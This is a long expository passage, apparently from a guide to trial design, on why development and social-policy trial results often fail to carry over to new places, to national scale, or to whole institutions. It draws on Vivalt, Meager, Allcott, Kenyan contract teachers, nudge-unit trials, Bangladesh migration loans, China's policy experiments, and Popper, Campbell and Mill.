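*How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) tests whether policies have similar effects in different places, using results from 635 papers on 20 kinds of development programme, including school meals, bed nets and microfinance. *Generalisability*, a chapter of an online guide to trial design, summarises the findings. Someone who uses one study to predict whether a similar programme will raise or lower an outcome elsewhere will be right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. A simple forecast of the effect's size is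 likely to be wrong by about 249 per cent. If the effect were 2 points, the forecast would miss by about 5.

Those figures are for the median combination of programme and outcome, and predictions for some combinations are much more accurate. In slides that predate the paper's publication, Vivalt (2019) lists three for which the predicted direction is right at least 90 per cent of the time: bed nets and malaria, conditional cash transfers and school enrolment, and text-message reminders and attendance. For most outcomes of microfinance and financial literacy training, the prediction is only slightly better than a coin toss. Programmes that do very little tend to score badly on this measure because small differences between places can reverse the sign of an effect near zero, though mistakes of that kind also do the least harm.

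Vivalt also found that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after controlling for sample size. Who runs a policy can therefore matter as much as where it is run. A trial of contract teachers in Kenya also suggests this. In an online discussion, *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all it's cut out to be?*, Vivalt wrote that a Kenyan result does not generalize very well even within Kenya.

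Published results differ partly by chance, since trials in two places would produce different estimates even if the policy had the same effect in both. Meager (2019), in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, separated chance from real variation in seven randomized trials of microcredit (small loans to poor households). The trials took place in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia, Morocco and the Philippines. The loans differed a good deal, with annual interest rates ranging from 12 per cent in Ethiopia to 100 per cent in Mexico.

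Meager's method is a hierarchical model, which in its simplest form has two layers:

$$\hat\tau_k \sim N(\tau_k,\, se_k^2), \qquad \tau_k \sim N(\tau,\, \sigma^2).$$

In the first layer, the estimate from site $k$ varies by chance around that site's true effect $\tau_k$, with standard error $se_k$. In the second, the true effects vary around a general average $\tau$ with variance $\sigma^2$. If $\sigma^2$ is zero, a trial in Mexico teaches a government in Ethiopia as much as a trial in Ethiopia would. If it is very large, the Mexican trial teaches Ethiopia almost nothing. The share of the variation at site $k$ that comes from chance is

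$$\omega_k = \frac{se_k^2}{\sigma^2 + se_k^2},$$

and the model moves each site's estimate towards the general average by that share. For example, if the average effect is 7 dollars, a trial reports 27, and half of the variation is chance, the model's estimate for that site is 17.

Chance accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in results among the seven trials, across six outcomes and several ways of measuring that share. Access to microcredit raised household business profits by an average of about $7 a fortnight, adjusted for local prices, compared with profits of about $95 in the control groups. For the next comparable site, the model predicts a 25 per cent chance that access lowers profits, a 50 per cent chance that it raises them by up to $11, and a 25 per cent chance that it raises them by more.

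Meager regards this as reasonable external validity. The forecast that microcredit will not transform most households' incomes seems to hold across countries. But the results were similar largely because households that had no business before saw little change in profits in any country with data on this. Households that already had a business gained more on average, and their gains varied much more from country to country.

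Chance explains far less of the variation in Vivalt's larger collection, about 9 per cent according to the slides. The two analyses cover different programmes, so both figures could be right. Meager also points out that Vivalt included non-randomized studies, which may have added variation.

### Which places agree to host trials?

Meager's forecast applies to a new site that resembles the first seven. Allcott warns that places that host trials may differ systematically from those that don't, and calls the resulting error site selection bias. When researchers asked 200 American job-training centres to take part in a trial, only 16 agreed. Of 1,903 microlenders in a global database, about 2 per cent had been partners in trials, and these differed from the rest on six of eight characteristics, including size and average loan.

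Two large trials in the 1990s tested an operation on the carotid artery in the neck, and admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The operation did well, and its use nearly doubled. Patients died at a significantly higher rate in hospitals outside the trials than in them, and drugs might have been a better choice for some patients.

The bias can also make a trial understate how well a programme would work elsewhere. An organisation keen to test new ideas may already run several good programmes, so one more adds less there than it would in other places.

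To measure the bias, Allcott used a programme tested in many places. The energy company Opower sent households letters that compared their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggested ways to save. By February 2013, 58 electricity suppliers had tested the letters in 111 trials with 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average saving at the next 101, adjusting for differences between the households in two ways.

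| | Reduction in electricity use |
|---|---|
| First ten sites, measured | about 1.7% |
| Later 101 sites, forecast by reweighting | 1.67% |
| Later 101 sites, forecast by a linear model | 1.92% |
| Later 101 sites, measured | 1.26% |

Reweighting hardly helped, and the linear model made the forecast worse. Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than other homes, and they were more common at the later sites (36 per cent compared with 12), so the linear model predicted larger savings there. The actual savings were smaller, for reasons mostly missing from the household records. The early suppliers tended to serve richer and more environmentally minded areas, where people responded more. Suppliers often started with their heaviest users, who had more to save. Many investor-owned suppliers joined later, and the letters worked less well on their customers. The forecasts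 would have overstated a national programme's first-year savings by $560 million to $920 million.

Allcott found that trial results from other sites still predicted a site's savings better than a non-experimental study at the site itself did.

### The case that transfer is learnable

Many economists accept that effects vary and think the solution is to run more trials. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, whom Allcott quotes, advise researchers to "look for more evidence, so that a more general picture begins to emerge".

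In Allcott's model, carrying a result from one site to another requires assuming that similar people would respond identically in both, which is rarely plausible. With many sites, the effects can differ as long as the differences average out, which they tend to do if the sites are chosen at random. The job-training evaluators had hoped to choose centres this way.

Researchers can also plan trials in several countries from the start. One such project tested a "graduation" programme in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. It gave extremely poor households an asset such as goats or chickens, along with training and help with living costs. Deaton and Cartwright report largely positive and lasting effects everywhere except Honduras, where the chickens died. A separate trial in South India did not repeat the success, but its control group could get much the same benefits from other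 sources. This gives the next government a reason to check what help poor households already receive.

Theory can supply such checks in advance. In several trials, small subsidies raised school attendance by a surprising amount. The economists Michael Kremer and Alaka Holla suggest that many families could almost afford to send a child to school. If so, another country should find out how many of its families are in that position before it copies the policy. Deaton and Cartwright favour using trials this way, to learn why a policy works. Vivalt agrees that theory should make results easier to predict but doubts that it will solve the problem completely, because so much depends on the details of how a policy is carried out.

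Recent work gives the defenders some support. In *Identifying and Measuring Treatment-Effect Heterogeneity across Sites through Within-Site Randomization*, Hoshino (2026) reanalysed a programme's effects on household consumption in 40 Honduran villages. In the raw estimates, a village's population and distance explained only 14 per cent of the variation in effects. After Hoshino removed the noise from sampling a limited number of households in each village, the same two factors explained 62 per cent. Both figures are very uncertain with so few villages, but they suggest that sampling noise can make effects look more erratic than they are.

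Choosing where to run a trial is still hard. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) considers a trial in Bangladesh that encouraged rural families in the district of Gaibandha to receive money transfers from relatives who had migrated to Dhaka. One later analysis found that Noakhali would have been a better district for learning about the rest of the country, and another recommended Pabna. The 2025 paper compares all three districts on the assumption that effects differ between places only because of 13 recorded characteristics. If an unrecorded characteristic also matters, as it did with Opower's letters, the comparison may favor the wrong district.

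### What would thousands of trials change?

An AI could take the defenders' advice much further than people have. Suppose a government lets it run 5,000 trials in randomly chosen districts that cannot refuse to take part. The AI then fits a model of how effects vary with local conditions.

This would largely cancel out chance errors. It would also remove site selection bias for the country as a whole, because the districts in the trials would be a random sample of all districts. The AI could also keep a record of every result, and so avoid the bias it would inherit if it learned only from published trials. *Generalisability* cites a comparison of 126 trials by American government "nudge units", which test small changes to letters and forms, with similar trials in academic journals. The average effect was 1.4 percentage points in the government trials and 8.7 in the journals, and selective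 publication explained about 70 per cent of the gap.

More sites would also help to separate the effects of different local conditions. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) studies how well trials in some countries can predict the effect in another. For example, microcredit lenders in one country might offer small loans and not advertise, while those in a second offer large loans and advertise heavily. If the effect is 1.2 units larger in the second country, loan size could account for all of the difference or none of it, or large loans could reduce the effect while advertising more than makes up for it. The two trials fit all of these explanations equally well, even with a million participants each, so they can't determine the effect in a third country with large loans and no advertising.

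Boyarsky and colleagues narrow the range by adding assumptions. If neither feature can change the effect by more than 1 unit, loan size must account for between 0.2 and 1 of the 1.2 units. They apply this approach to data from Meager's trials, using six of the countries to predict the effect in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Six countries provide at most five independent comparisons, but the model has nine terms for local conditions, so at least four combinations of those terms remain undetermined. With thousands of suitably varied districts, the AI would have far more comparisons than terms.

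Trials in 5,000 districts would still cover less than half of one per cent of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of twenty yes-or-no district features. To predict a policy's results for the other combinations, the AI would have to assume that most features affect the results separately, or that their interactions are small. That assumption may be reasonable, and the AI could test it on the combinations it had sampled.

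In the welfare example, each district got only one of the two rules, which kept most spillovers inside the district. Hoshino shows that a trial with this design cannot measure how much effects vary among similar districts. Suppose the choice of rule makes no difference, and half of the districts would have an average income of $15,000 under either rule and the other half $17,000. Now suppose the work rule would raise average income from $15,000 to $17,000 in half of the districts and lower it from $17,000 to $15,000 in the rest. In both cases, about half of the districts under each rule end the year at $15,000 and half at $17,000. The AI therefore could not tell whether the work rule did nothing or helped half of the districts and harmed the other half, no matter how many districts it added.

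Assigning some households in a district to the work rule and others to the flat rule would distinguish the two cases. But households on the work rule might take jobs from neighbours on the flat rule, and these spillovers, which the original design avoided, would distort the comparison. The AI could use both designs and compare the results, though it would need a model of the spillovers to interpret any difference.

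Running more trials doesn't show how a policy works under conditions that none of them included. If all 5,000 trials take place during five years of steady growth, the AI has plenty of evidence about districts but almost none about recessions. Models that fit the data equally well could make opposite forecasts for a recession, and a more flexible model would only increase the number of conflicting forecasts that fit. Even trials that cover varied conditions may not be enough if the sites chose to take part. Allcott thought that even 111 trials of Opower's letters might not allow an unbiased forecast for the whole United States.

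The AI could use evidence from outside the trials, such as how earlier recessions affected hiring or which districts have job centres. An AI can read local records and past research quickly, and this may help it predict results in other places more than another thousand trials would. But its conclusions would then depend on theory and observational studies, so it would lose the main advantage of randomization, which is that it requires few assumptions.

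Often the AI could also run a small trial in the new place instead of relying only on results from elsewhere. The job-finding example of Thompson sampling began by treating every success rate as equally likely. An AI with results from other places could start from those instead and update its estimates as local results arrive. This would work well for policies that show their effects quickly and are easy to reverse. But a local trial only shows how a policy works under the conditions at the time. If the AI tested the work rule this year, it would still not know how households would fare in the next recession, when there may be few jobs that would earn them the bonus.

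## Why do policies that worked in a trial fail when everyone gets them?

When a government extends a policy to everyone, it can disappoint even in the place where researchers tested it. This happened in Kenya with a plan to hire extra primary school teachers.

### The same contract from two employers

Most teachers in Kenyan public schools are civil servants with permanent jobs, and in 2009 they earned about $261 a month. Contract teachers have similar qualifications but are paid less and hired for a fixed term, which gives them a reason to work hard so that their contracts are renewed. Trials in western Kenya and India had found that contract teachers raised test scores at low cost. In 2009 the Kenyan government announced a national contract-teacher programme.

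*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that ran inside this programme. The trial covered 192 public schools with high pupil-teacher ratios, across all eight provinces, and a lottery divided them into three groups of 64. One group got no extra teacher. The other two got contract teachers, managed by a charity, World Vision Kenya, in one group and by the Ministry of Education in the other. The contracts and the timetable were the same in both groups. Because a lottery decided who was in charge, any gap between the charity and the ministry is unlikely to come from differences between populations.

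After 17 months, pupils in the charity's schools scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than pupils in schools with no extra teacher, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile. In the ministry's schools, the gain was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The gap depends on a statistical adjustment. By chance, the ministry's schools had higher scores before the trial began. Comparing only final scores gives gains of 0.15 for the charity and 0.12 for the ministry. Bold and colleagues checked the lottery and the test data, found no serious fault, and adjusted for the starting scores. The adjustment is reasonable, but the evidence is only moderately strong, because chance alone would produce a gap as large as theirs about 4 to 9 times in 100, depending on the method of adjustment.

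The ministry's teachers were at least as qualified as the charity's, but they waited longer for their pay, three months on average compared with two. An extra month's delay was associated with a loss in scores equal to about a third of the gap. Inspectors or other monitors visited 85 per cent of the schools with ministry teachers and 96 per cent of those with charity teachers.

Politics seems to have mattered more. In October 2010, four months after the trial's teachers started work, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them, filed a lawsuit and eventually called a national strike. In September 2011 the government gave way and made all 18,000 permanent.

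This deal did not cover the teachers in the trial, but those who worked for the ministry may have expected it to be extended to them. Almost 40 per cent of them thought the union represented their interests, compared with 15 per cent of the charity's teachers. Teachers who expect a permanent job regardless of performance have less reason to work for a renewal. In the ministry's schools, test-score gains were about 0.3 standard deviations lower where the teacher had been in contact with the union, and about 0.25 lower where one of the 18,000 worked in the same school. Neither pattern appeared in the charity's schools. Bold and colleagues estimate that the backlash accounts for roughly half of the gap, but this part of the evidence is only a correlation because no lottery decided which teachers met the union.

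A charity that hires a few dozen teachers is unlikely to provoke a national strike, so a small pilot can't measure a strike's effect. The economist Daron Acemoglu calls this kind of reaction a "seesaw effect", when groups that stand to lose from a large reform push back.

The trial also suggests that the ministry could have done better. Bold and colleagues varied teachers' pay, who hired them, and whether the school's management committee received training in overseeing them. With higher pay, central hiring and a trained committee, the ministry's schools gained 0.53 standard deviations. The national programme left out the training. The schools in the trial that most closely matched it did worse than schools with no extra teacher, though the difference was not statistically significant. Each of these combinations covered only four schools, so the figures are very uncertain.

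### Small trials and lucky results

Sometimes a policy works as well at scale as it ever did, but the early trials exaggerated its effect. The nudge trials in the previous section had an average effect of 8.7 percentage points in academic journals but only 1.4 in government units. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022), which made that comparison, found that selective publication was the main reason for the gap and that small samples made the exaggeration worse. Most of the rest of the gap came from differences in the nudges. Journal studies more often involved meeting people in person, for example, while the government units tended to send letters and emails.

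In the 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos report that the median nudge in the journals reached 484 people, enough to reliably detect only effects of at least 6.3 percentage points. The median nudge from the government units reached 10,006 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.8 points.

The arithmetic of small samples explains why this matters. A trial that can just detect 6.3 points has a standard error of about 2.25, so its estimate must exceed about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. Suppose the true effect is 1.4 points and journals publish only significant gains. The average published estimate is then

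$$E[\hat\tau \mid \hat\tau > c] = \tau + se\,\frac{\phi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)}, \qquad a = \frac{c-\tau}{se},$$

where $\tau$ is the true effect, $\hat\tau$ the estimate, $c$ the threshold of 4.4, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ the height of the standard normal curve and the area to its left. This comes to about 5.5 points, four times the truth. Only about one trial in eleven would pass the threshold, and each of those would be honest work that happened to be lucky. In the government units' larger trials, nearly every estimate would pass, and the average would stay at 1.4.

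Journals seem to favour trials with significant results. Among the published studies, more than four times as many had a best result just above the significance threshold as just below it. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a trial with no significant result had about a 10 per cent chance of publication. The government units recorded every trial, and their results show no jump at the threshold.

### Moving up a queue for a fixed number of jobs

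Other policies do help people in a trial, but only because few people get them. When many people respond to a policy at once, they can change wages, prices or the number of job vacancies, which changes how the policy affects each of them. Economists call these general equilibrium effects.

Suppose 1,000 people compete for 400 jobs. Coaching moves people up the queue, making a coached person 1.5 times as likely to get a job as an uncoached one. If a share $s$ of the job seekers get coaching, an uncoached person's chance of a job is $0.4/(1+0.5s)$, and a coached person's chance is $0.6/(1+0.5s)$.

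| Share coached | Coached people who find work | Uncoached people who find work | Gap that a trial would report | Total in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% | – | 400 |
| 10% | 57% | 38% | 19 points | 400 |
| 50% | 48% | 32% | 16 points | 400 |
| Everyone | 40% | – | – | 400 |

A trial that coached 100 of 1,000 job seekers would show a gain of 19 points, and a government might then pay to coach all 1,000. Nobody would be better off, because nobody would gain an advantage over the others. The harm to uncoached people would also be hard to detect in the small trial, because the 100 coached people would gain about 17 jobs at the expense of the other 900, lowering each uncoached person's chance of a job by less than 2 points.

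The example assumes that employers never create extra jobs. In many economic models they do, because keener applicants make vacancies easier to fill, so coaching some people need not hurt the rest. The French placement trial in the first section could test this because it varied the share of job seekers who were offered help in each area. According to a summary by the research network J-PAL, after eight months young people offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than those in the same areas who were not. But those without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than people in areas with no programme. Compared with having no programme, the offer therefore raised the chance of a long-term job by only about 0.4 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

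In the most competitive job markets, the loss to people without an offer was 7.7 points. Crepon and colleagues warn that a programme of this kind can become "musical chairs". But the average loss of 2.1 points is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and it was mainly among men. The researchers also had no data on job seekers who were ineligible for the programme, some of whom may have lost jobs because of it.

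### Loans that went to people who would have travelled anyway

In rural northern Bangladesh, work is scarce and food is expensive in the weeks before the main harvest. For *Under-investment in a Profitable Technology* (2014), Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak offered randomly chosen households $8.50 if someone left to find work elsewhere during this period. According to VoxDev's *The path to scale*, the share of households that sent someone rose from 36 to 58 per cent, and people in households that received the offer ate 550 to 700 more calories a day.

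The charity Evidence Action turned the idea into a programme called No Lean Season. In November 2017 the charity evaluator GiveWell (2017) judged it at least as cost-effective as its other priority programmes. That year a local lender began offering small travel loans on a much larger scale, in 734 villages with about 158,000 eligible households.

*External Validity and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of the expansion. The loan offer had raised migration by 25 to 40 percentage points in the pilots, but by only 6 at scale. A later draft, *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), puts the effect at scale at 12 points. In the 2022 analysis, the effect was 12 points in the districts that had hosted the pilots and zero in six new districts, although households in the two sets of districts looked similar. The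 move to new districts could explain at most a third of the decline.

The researchers also checked whether the extra migrants were displacing other workers. In each area with loans, they left one village without them, surrounded by villages that had them. If the migrants were taking other people's jobs, fewer people should have left that village to look for work. Slightly more did, though the difference could be due to chance.

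Mitchell and colleagues think the programme failed at scale because loan officers favoured households that would have sent a migrant anyway. If 35 of 100 eligible households will send a migrant without a loan, 25 will do so only with one, and 40 will not do so either way, a pilot that reaches every household produces 25 extra migrants. But a busy loan officer with a target of 35 loans can meet it fastest by visiting the 35 households that already plan to send someone. Every borrower then travels, and the programme produces no extra migrants. A manager can't easily detect this, because nobody can observe whether a particular household would have sent someone without the loan.

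After the 2017 season, 85 per cent of loan officers said they had been working to a numerical target. The Economist's *More is less* reports that many recruiters apparently had to sign up 450 migrants each. Only 40 to 60 per cent of eligible households recalled the lender doing anything about migration loans, and those with a history of migration were more likely to remember. Recall is an imperfect guide to whom the officers visited, and the researchers could not match their survey to the lender's records. But if officers favoured people who had migrated before, that would explain why the same loan had so much less effect in the same districts.

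Evidence Action closed the programme in 2019. In *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program*, it cited the weak 2017 results and the end of its relationship with its local partner, and stressed that it was not claiming migration subsidies don't work.

### When a policy works better at scale

Wider effects can also be beneficial. In the 2014 pilot in Bangladesh, loans raised migration by 25 percentage points in villages where 14 per cent of eligible households got an offer, and by 40 points where 70 per cent did. A trial that reached only a few households in each village would have underestimated how much the loans could raise migration. J-PAL's *Migration Subsidies and Rural Labor Markets in Bangladesh* reports that the subsidies also benefited households that got no offer.

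The Kenyan cash transfers studied by Egger and colleagues also affected neighbours who received nothing, but those neighbours gained. This probably differs from job coaching because coached people compete with everyone else for the same vacancies, whereas people with more cash spend some of it at local businesses, which can then sell more and pay out more. If those businesses had been unable to increase supply, the extra spending would mostly have raised prices and left the neighbours worse off, but Egger and colleagues found minimal inflation.

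### Testing a policy at the scale of its use

The economists Karthik Muralidharan and Paul Niehaus have called for more large-scale experiments. They want researchers to study samples that represent the whole population of interest, test programmes as large organisations would deliver them, and assign whole areas by lottery so that the results include spillovers.

Assigning whole areas is expensive because people in the same area tend to resemble each other. The Kenyan study tested 8,812 pupils at the end, but they came from only 188 schools, and about a third of the variation in scores was between schools. A standard formula gives the number of independently assigned pupils who would provide the same information:

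$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{8{,}812}{1 + 46 \times 0.33} \approx 550,$$

where $m$ is the number of pupils per school, here about 47, and $\rho$ is the share of the variation that lies between schools. Adjusting for earlier scores recovers some of the lost precision. Even so, Bold and colleagues calculate that each employer's schools could reliably reveal only an effect of about 0.26 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the 0.18 they found.

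The French design has the same weakness. Eligible graduates made up only 19 per cent of young job seekers, so raising the share of graduates offered help from 25 to 75 per cent raised the share of all young job seekers offered help by less than 10 points. Even with nearly 30,000 people in the trial, Crepon and colleagues could not tell whether offering help to more people caused more displacement.

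The economist John List recommends building the constraints of scale into the first trial by testing the ideal version of a programme alongside one with the staff and budget that a national programme would really have. The Kenyan trial did something similar by giving the ministry its own group of schools. Each extra version leaves fewer participants for the others, which is why some of the Kenyan combinations had only four schools. Testing under realistic constraints may also make a programme look less impressive, which a charity trying to raise money for it might not want.

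Selective publication is easier to fix, since researchers can register every trial in advance and report every result, as the American nudge units do. But none of these remedies helps if a government acts before the results are in, as Kenya's ministry did when it hired its 18,000 teachers a year before the trial's final tests.

### An AI that learns from small trials

If an AI runs many small trials and expands whichever policy scores best, it will tend to overestimate that policy's effect, because choosing the winner also selects for luck. Journals make the same mistake when they choose which results to publish. If the AI tests 20 policies that do nothing, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, the best-scoring one will appear to raise the outcome by about 3.7 points on average. The AI could largely correct this error by keeping every result and moving each estimate towards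 the average, as Meager's model does.

That correction deals only with chance. If the AI ran 5,000 trials of the coaching programme above, each with 10 per cent of local job seekers, it would become almost certain of a 19-point gain that disappears when everyone gets coaching. Its trials would also lack the strikes and overstretched staff that come with a national programme. Its errors would therefore usually be overestimates. It couldn't correct for this by marking every result down by the same amount, because it would then undervalue policies such as cash transfers, which can do more good than a comparison between neighbours suggests.

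An AI that delivered a policy itself might avoid some of these problems. Coaching software can give its millionth user the same session as its first, and it needs no loan officers with targets to meet. But the 1,000 people who used it would still be competing for only 400 jobs.

The AI could also learn how far trial results tend to fall short of expectations. The government units' nudges had an average effect of 1.4 percentage points. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict that average, the median forecast was 4 points, but among people who worked on nudges professionally it was 1.95. Experience of real programmes seems to make people less optimistic, and an AI that had learned mainly from journals would probably start with the higher forecast.

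To get that experience, the AI would have to measure what happens after a policy expands. A nationwide launch leaves no comparison group, and Bold and colleagues have no data on how Kenya's 18,000 teachers performed. The AI could instead extend a policy in stages, using a lottery to choose which districts go first, and check at each stage whether the gains persist. People in the last districts would wait longer for a policy that may help them. Once those districts joined, the comparison would end, so the AI could still miss effects that appear only when everyone is covered.

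## Can whole institutions be tested as programmes are?

A government can extend a cash benefit one district at a time, but it can't easily give half of its districts a new constitution. Property systems and welfare states are also hard to vary between districts, because they depend on national courts, taxes and borders. An AI comparing such institutions would lose several of the advantages it has when comparing programmes.

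### Why institutions are harder to test

Suppose a lottery picks three of six countries to adopt a new constitution, and each of those three later grows faster than all of the other three. There are 20 ways to choose three countries from six, so luck alone would produce this result one time in 20. With only four countries, two of them picked, it would do so one time in six. Few countries would enter such a lottery, so the AI could not reduce the role of luck by adding more.

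A test of a whole institution often has only one unit to study. Governments usually introduce a reform everywhere at once, which leaves only earlier years for comparison, as the psychologist Donald Campbell observed in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969). Connecticut cracked down on speeding after a record 324 traffic deaths in 1955. The next year there were 284, and the governor credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. But deaths had changed by about as much, or more, in each of the previous four years, and the year after a record tends to be closer to normal whatever the government does. Campbell concluded that the crackdown did some good but that at least part of the fall would have happened anyway. People are likely to make the same error of giving a new constitution all the credit, since a country that writes one after a crisis might have recovered under the old one.

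People can also move between units. Suppose two regions each have 100 workers, half earning $10,000 and half $30,000, so average earnings are $20,000 in both. One region raises taxes to fund a generous welfare state. Ten of its high earners move to the other region, and ten low earners move in from there. Average earnings are now $18,000 in the generous region and $22,000 in the other, although nobody's earnings have changed. The AI could correct this by grouping people according to where they lived before the reform. It still would not learn how the welfare state would have worked if the ten high earners had stayed and paid its taxes, and fewer people could leave if the whole country adopted it.

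How people respond to an institution depends on how long they expect it to last. If a government gives farmers secure ownership of their land for a five-year trial, they are unlikely to plant fruit trees that take seven years to pay for themselves. The trial could show no effect on planting, even if permanent ownership would have led to thousands of orchards. A short trial can also exaggerate effects. If a region cuts income tax for one year, people may do work that year that they would otherwise have done later.

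Some changes are also hard to undo. Suppose a reform is equally likely to gain a country one unit of welfare a year or to lose it two, and the government is planning for 20 years. If the government can reverse a bad result after two years, the expected outcome is

$$0.5 \times 20 - 0.5 \times 4 = +8.$$

If it can't, the expected outcome is

$$0.5 \times 20 - 0.5 \times 40 = -10.$$

Whether a reform is worth trying can depend on whether it can be undone. Kenya's government would have found it hard to take back permanent jobs from 18,000 teachers, and a country that abolishes elections loses its usual way of correcting the mistake.

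### Four decades of experiments in China

China's central government often tries a policy in a few places before deciding whether to adopt it nationally. Many of these experiments test ordinary programmes such as crop insurance, but some alter institutions, for example by changing who controls a county's budget. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions began between 1980 and 2020. The average experiment lasted 2.25 years, and about a quarter had only one site. About 54 per cent of the 633 experiments led to a national policy.

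The commission that oversees many of the experiments wanted the sites to be representative, but in 80.7 per cent of the experiments the sites were richer on average than the places left out. The gap was statistically significant in about half of all the experiments.

Career incentives explain part of the bias towards richer places. Local leaders who took part in successful experiments were 22.3 per cent more likely to win promotion, while failed experiments brought no such advantage. Leaders with more to gain from promotion joined more experiments. Personal ties also mattered. When a new minister had once worked in a province, the ministry assigned that province 28.8 per cent more experiments. Wang and Yang estimate that motives like these account for nearly half of the bias. Ministries also tended to avoid places with recent unrest, where a new institution might matter most, so they learned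 least about those places.

Local governments then worked unusually hard to make the trials succeed. They spent about 5 per cent more in the policy area being tested, especially where leaders had strong career incentives. When a policy became national, places without a trial did not increase their spending in the same way.

The central government seems not to have allowed for this fully. For example, if an unexpected windfall doubled a trial county's revenue from land, the policy on trial became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. The windfall had nothing to do with the policy, but it probably made the county's results look better. Once policies went national, their estimated effects on economic growth were 74 per cent smaller in the new places than at the trial sites. The new places that most resembled the trial sites gained most, which favoured richer regions.

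One of the experiments let provinces deal directly with counties, bypassing the prefectures in between and giving the counties more control over their finances. More than 1,100 counties joined between 2003 and 2013. The early sites were much richer than other counties, and the reform appeared to help them grow. Later rounds included poorer counties, which did worse under it; without those rounds, the government would have seen only the gains. Wang and Yang project that a national version would have helped some counties and hurt others, with no net effect on growth. The government ended the experiment in 2015 without extending it to the whole country.

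The 2026 paper *Fixed Effects as Generated Regressors* offers a kinder explanation for the choice of sites, suggesting that places good at organising reforms can work out details that other places then copy. If that were the main reason, ministries should have favoured rich places most strongly when a policy was complicated, but Wang and Yang found that they favoured them slightly less in those cases.

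The published version, Wang and Yang (2025), reaches the same main conclusions. These conclusions don't imply that China should have adopted its policies untested, and greater central control has had drawbacks of its own. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, trace about 80 per cent of new policy ideas between 2004 and 2020 to local governments. After 2013 the central government tightened its control, and local governments became twice as likely to copy its directives word for word. Top-down industrial policies suited local industries 18 to 22 per cent less well. Luo, Wang and Yang estimate that this poorer fit reduced output by 400 billion yuan.

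An AI could avoid some of China's mistakes by choosing the trial sites by lottery, and it would have no career to advance. But the local officials who carried out its trials would still want promotion, which would give them a reason to spend more while the AI was monitoring them.

### Popper, Campbell and Mill on trying out a new society

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that reformers should not experiment on whole societies. As *Piecemeal Social Engineering* explains, he argued that the growth of knowledge shapes history, and that nobody can predict what people will come to know. A plan for an entire society therefore relies on impossible forecasts. He preferred small reforms, which let reformers compare the results with their expectations and correct their mistakes. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy*, Popper also tells reformers to avoid changes so complex that they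 cannot disentangle causes from effects.

The Econlib essay objects that piecemeal change produced America's flawed health care system. Small steps can indeed add up to a bad system, but Popper also wanted reformers to check each step and learn from it, which legislators often fail to do.

Campbell wanted a whole society to work this way. *Methods for the Experimenting Society* (Campbell, 1991), written in 1971, describes a country that tries out solutions to its problems, evaluates them rigorously, and moves on when one fails. Different regions would try different reforms and check one another's discoveries. He called this "a method ideology, not a content ideology", because capitalist and communist countries could both adopt it. He expected their institutions to grow more alike if they did, because he assumed that people everywhere want some of the same things from life. If they don't,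 two countries could run identical experiments and rightly choose different institutions. Campbell left it to politics to decide how much weight each measurement should get.

Campbell also had a remedy for the kind of pressure Chinese officials faced. He thought politicians should commit to solving a problem instead of to a particular solution. They could promise to try policy A for five years and switch to policy B if nothing improved, so that a failed trial would not end anyone's career. But he had doubts about his own proposal, because the most reliable experiments require the kind of control over people that prisons and armies have, while his ideal society was supposed to be voluntary. He thought the society's designers should be the first to reject it if it proved unworkable.

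John Stuart Mill had proposed a voluntary approach in the nineteenth century. He thought that private property had served England well, but that socialists deserved an "opportunity of trial". Liberty Matters' *Mill and Experimentation* finds three conditions for such trials in his *Principles of Political Economy*. People must join voluntarily, the trial must be on a moderate scale, and a successful arrangement must spread by example. (Mill's separate idea that people can test a conception of the good by living according to it, which Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, traces through the work of Elizabeth Anderson, concerns values more than institutions.)

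Mill's conditions protect people who want no part in the experiment, but they make its results harder to interpret. People who volunteer for a commune are probably more willing to share than most, so a commune could thrive even if socialism would fail as a national system. A commune could also fail because its most productive members leave for better pay, which would be harder if the whole country were socialist. And a commune that buys its tools at market prices cannot show whether an economy could do without markets.

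Spreading arrangements by example works best if people copy them because they succeed. In China, Luo and colleagues found that adoption of local policies elsewhere fell by about 40 per cent as soon as the officials who had created them left office. Other places had apparently been copying the policies partly because their creators were promoting them.

### Reforms that work only together

Popper's method relies on small steps leading to a better society. The philosopher Gerald Gaus thought they often would not, because the effect of one institution depends on the others around it.

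Suppose a country makes it hard to dismiss workers and pays the unemployed very little. It is considering two reforms, easier dismissal and generous unemployment benefits, and scores the results on an index of welfare that starts at 100.

| | Low benefits | Generous benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal is hard | 100 | 97 |
| Dismissal is easy | 94 | 108 |

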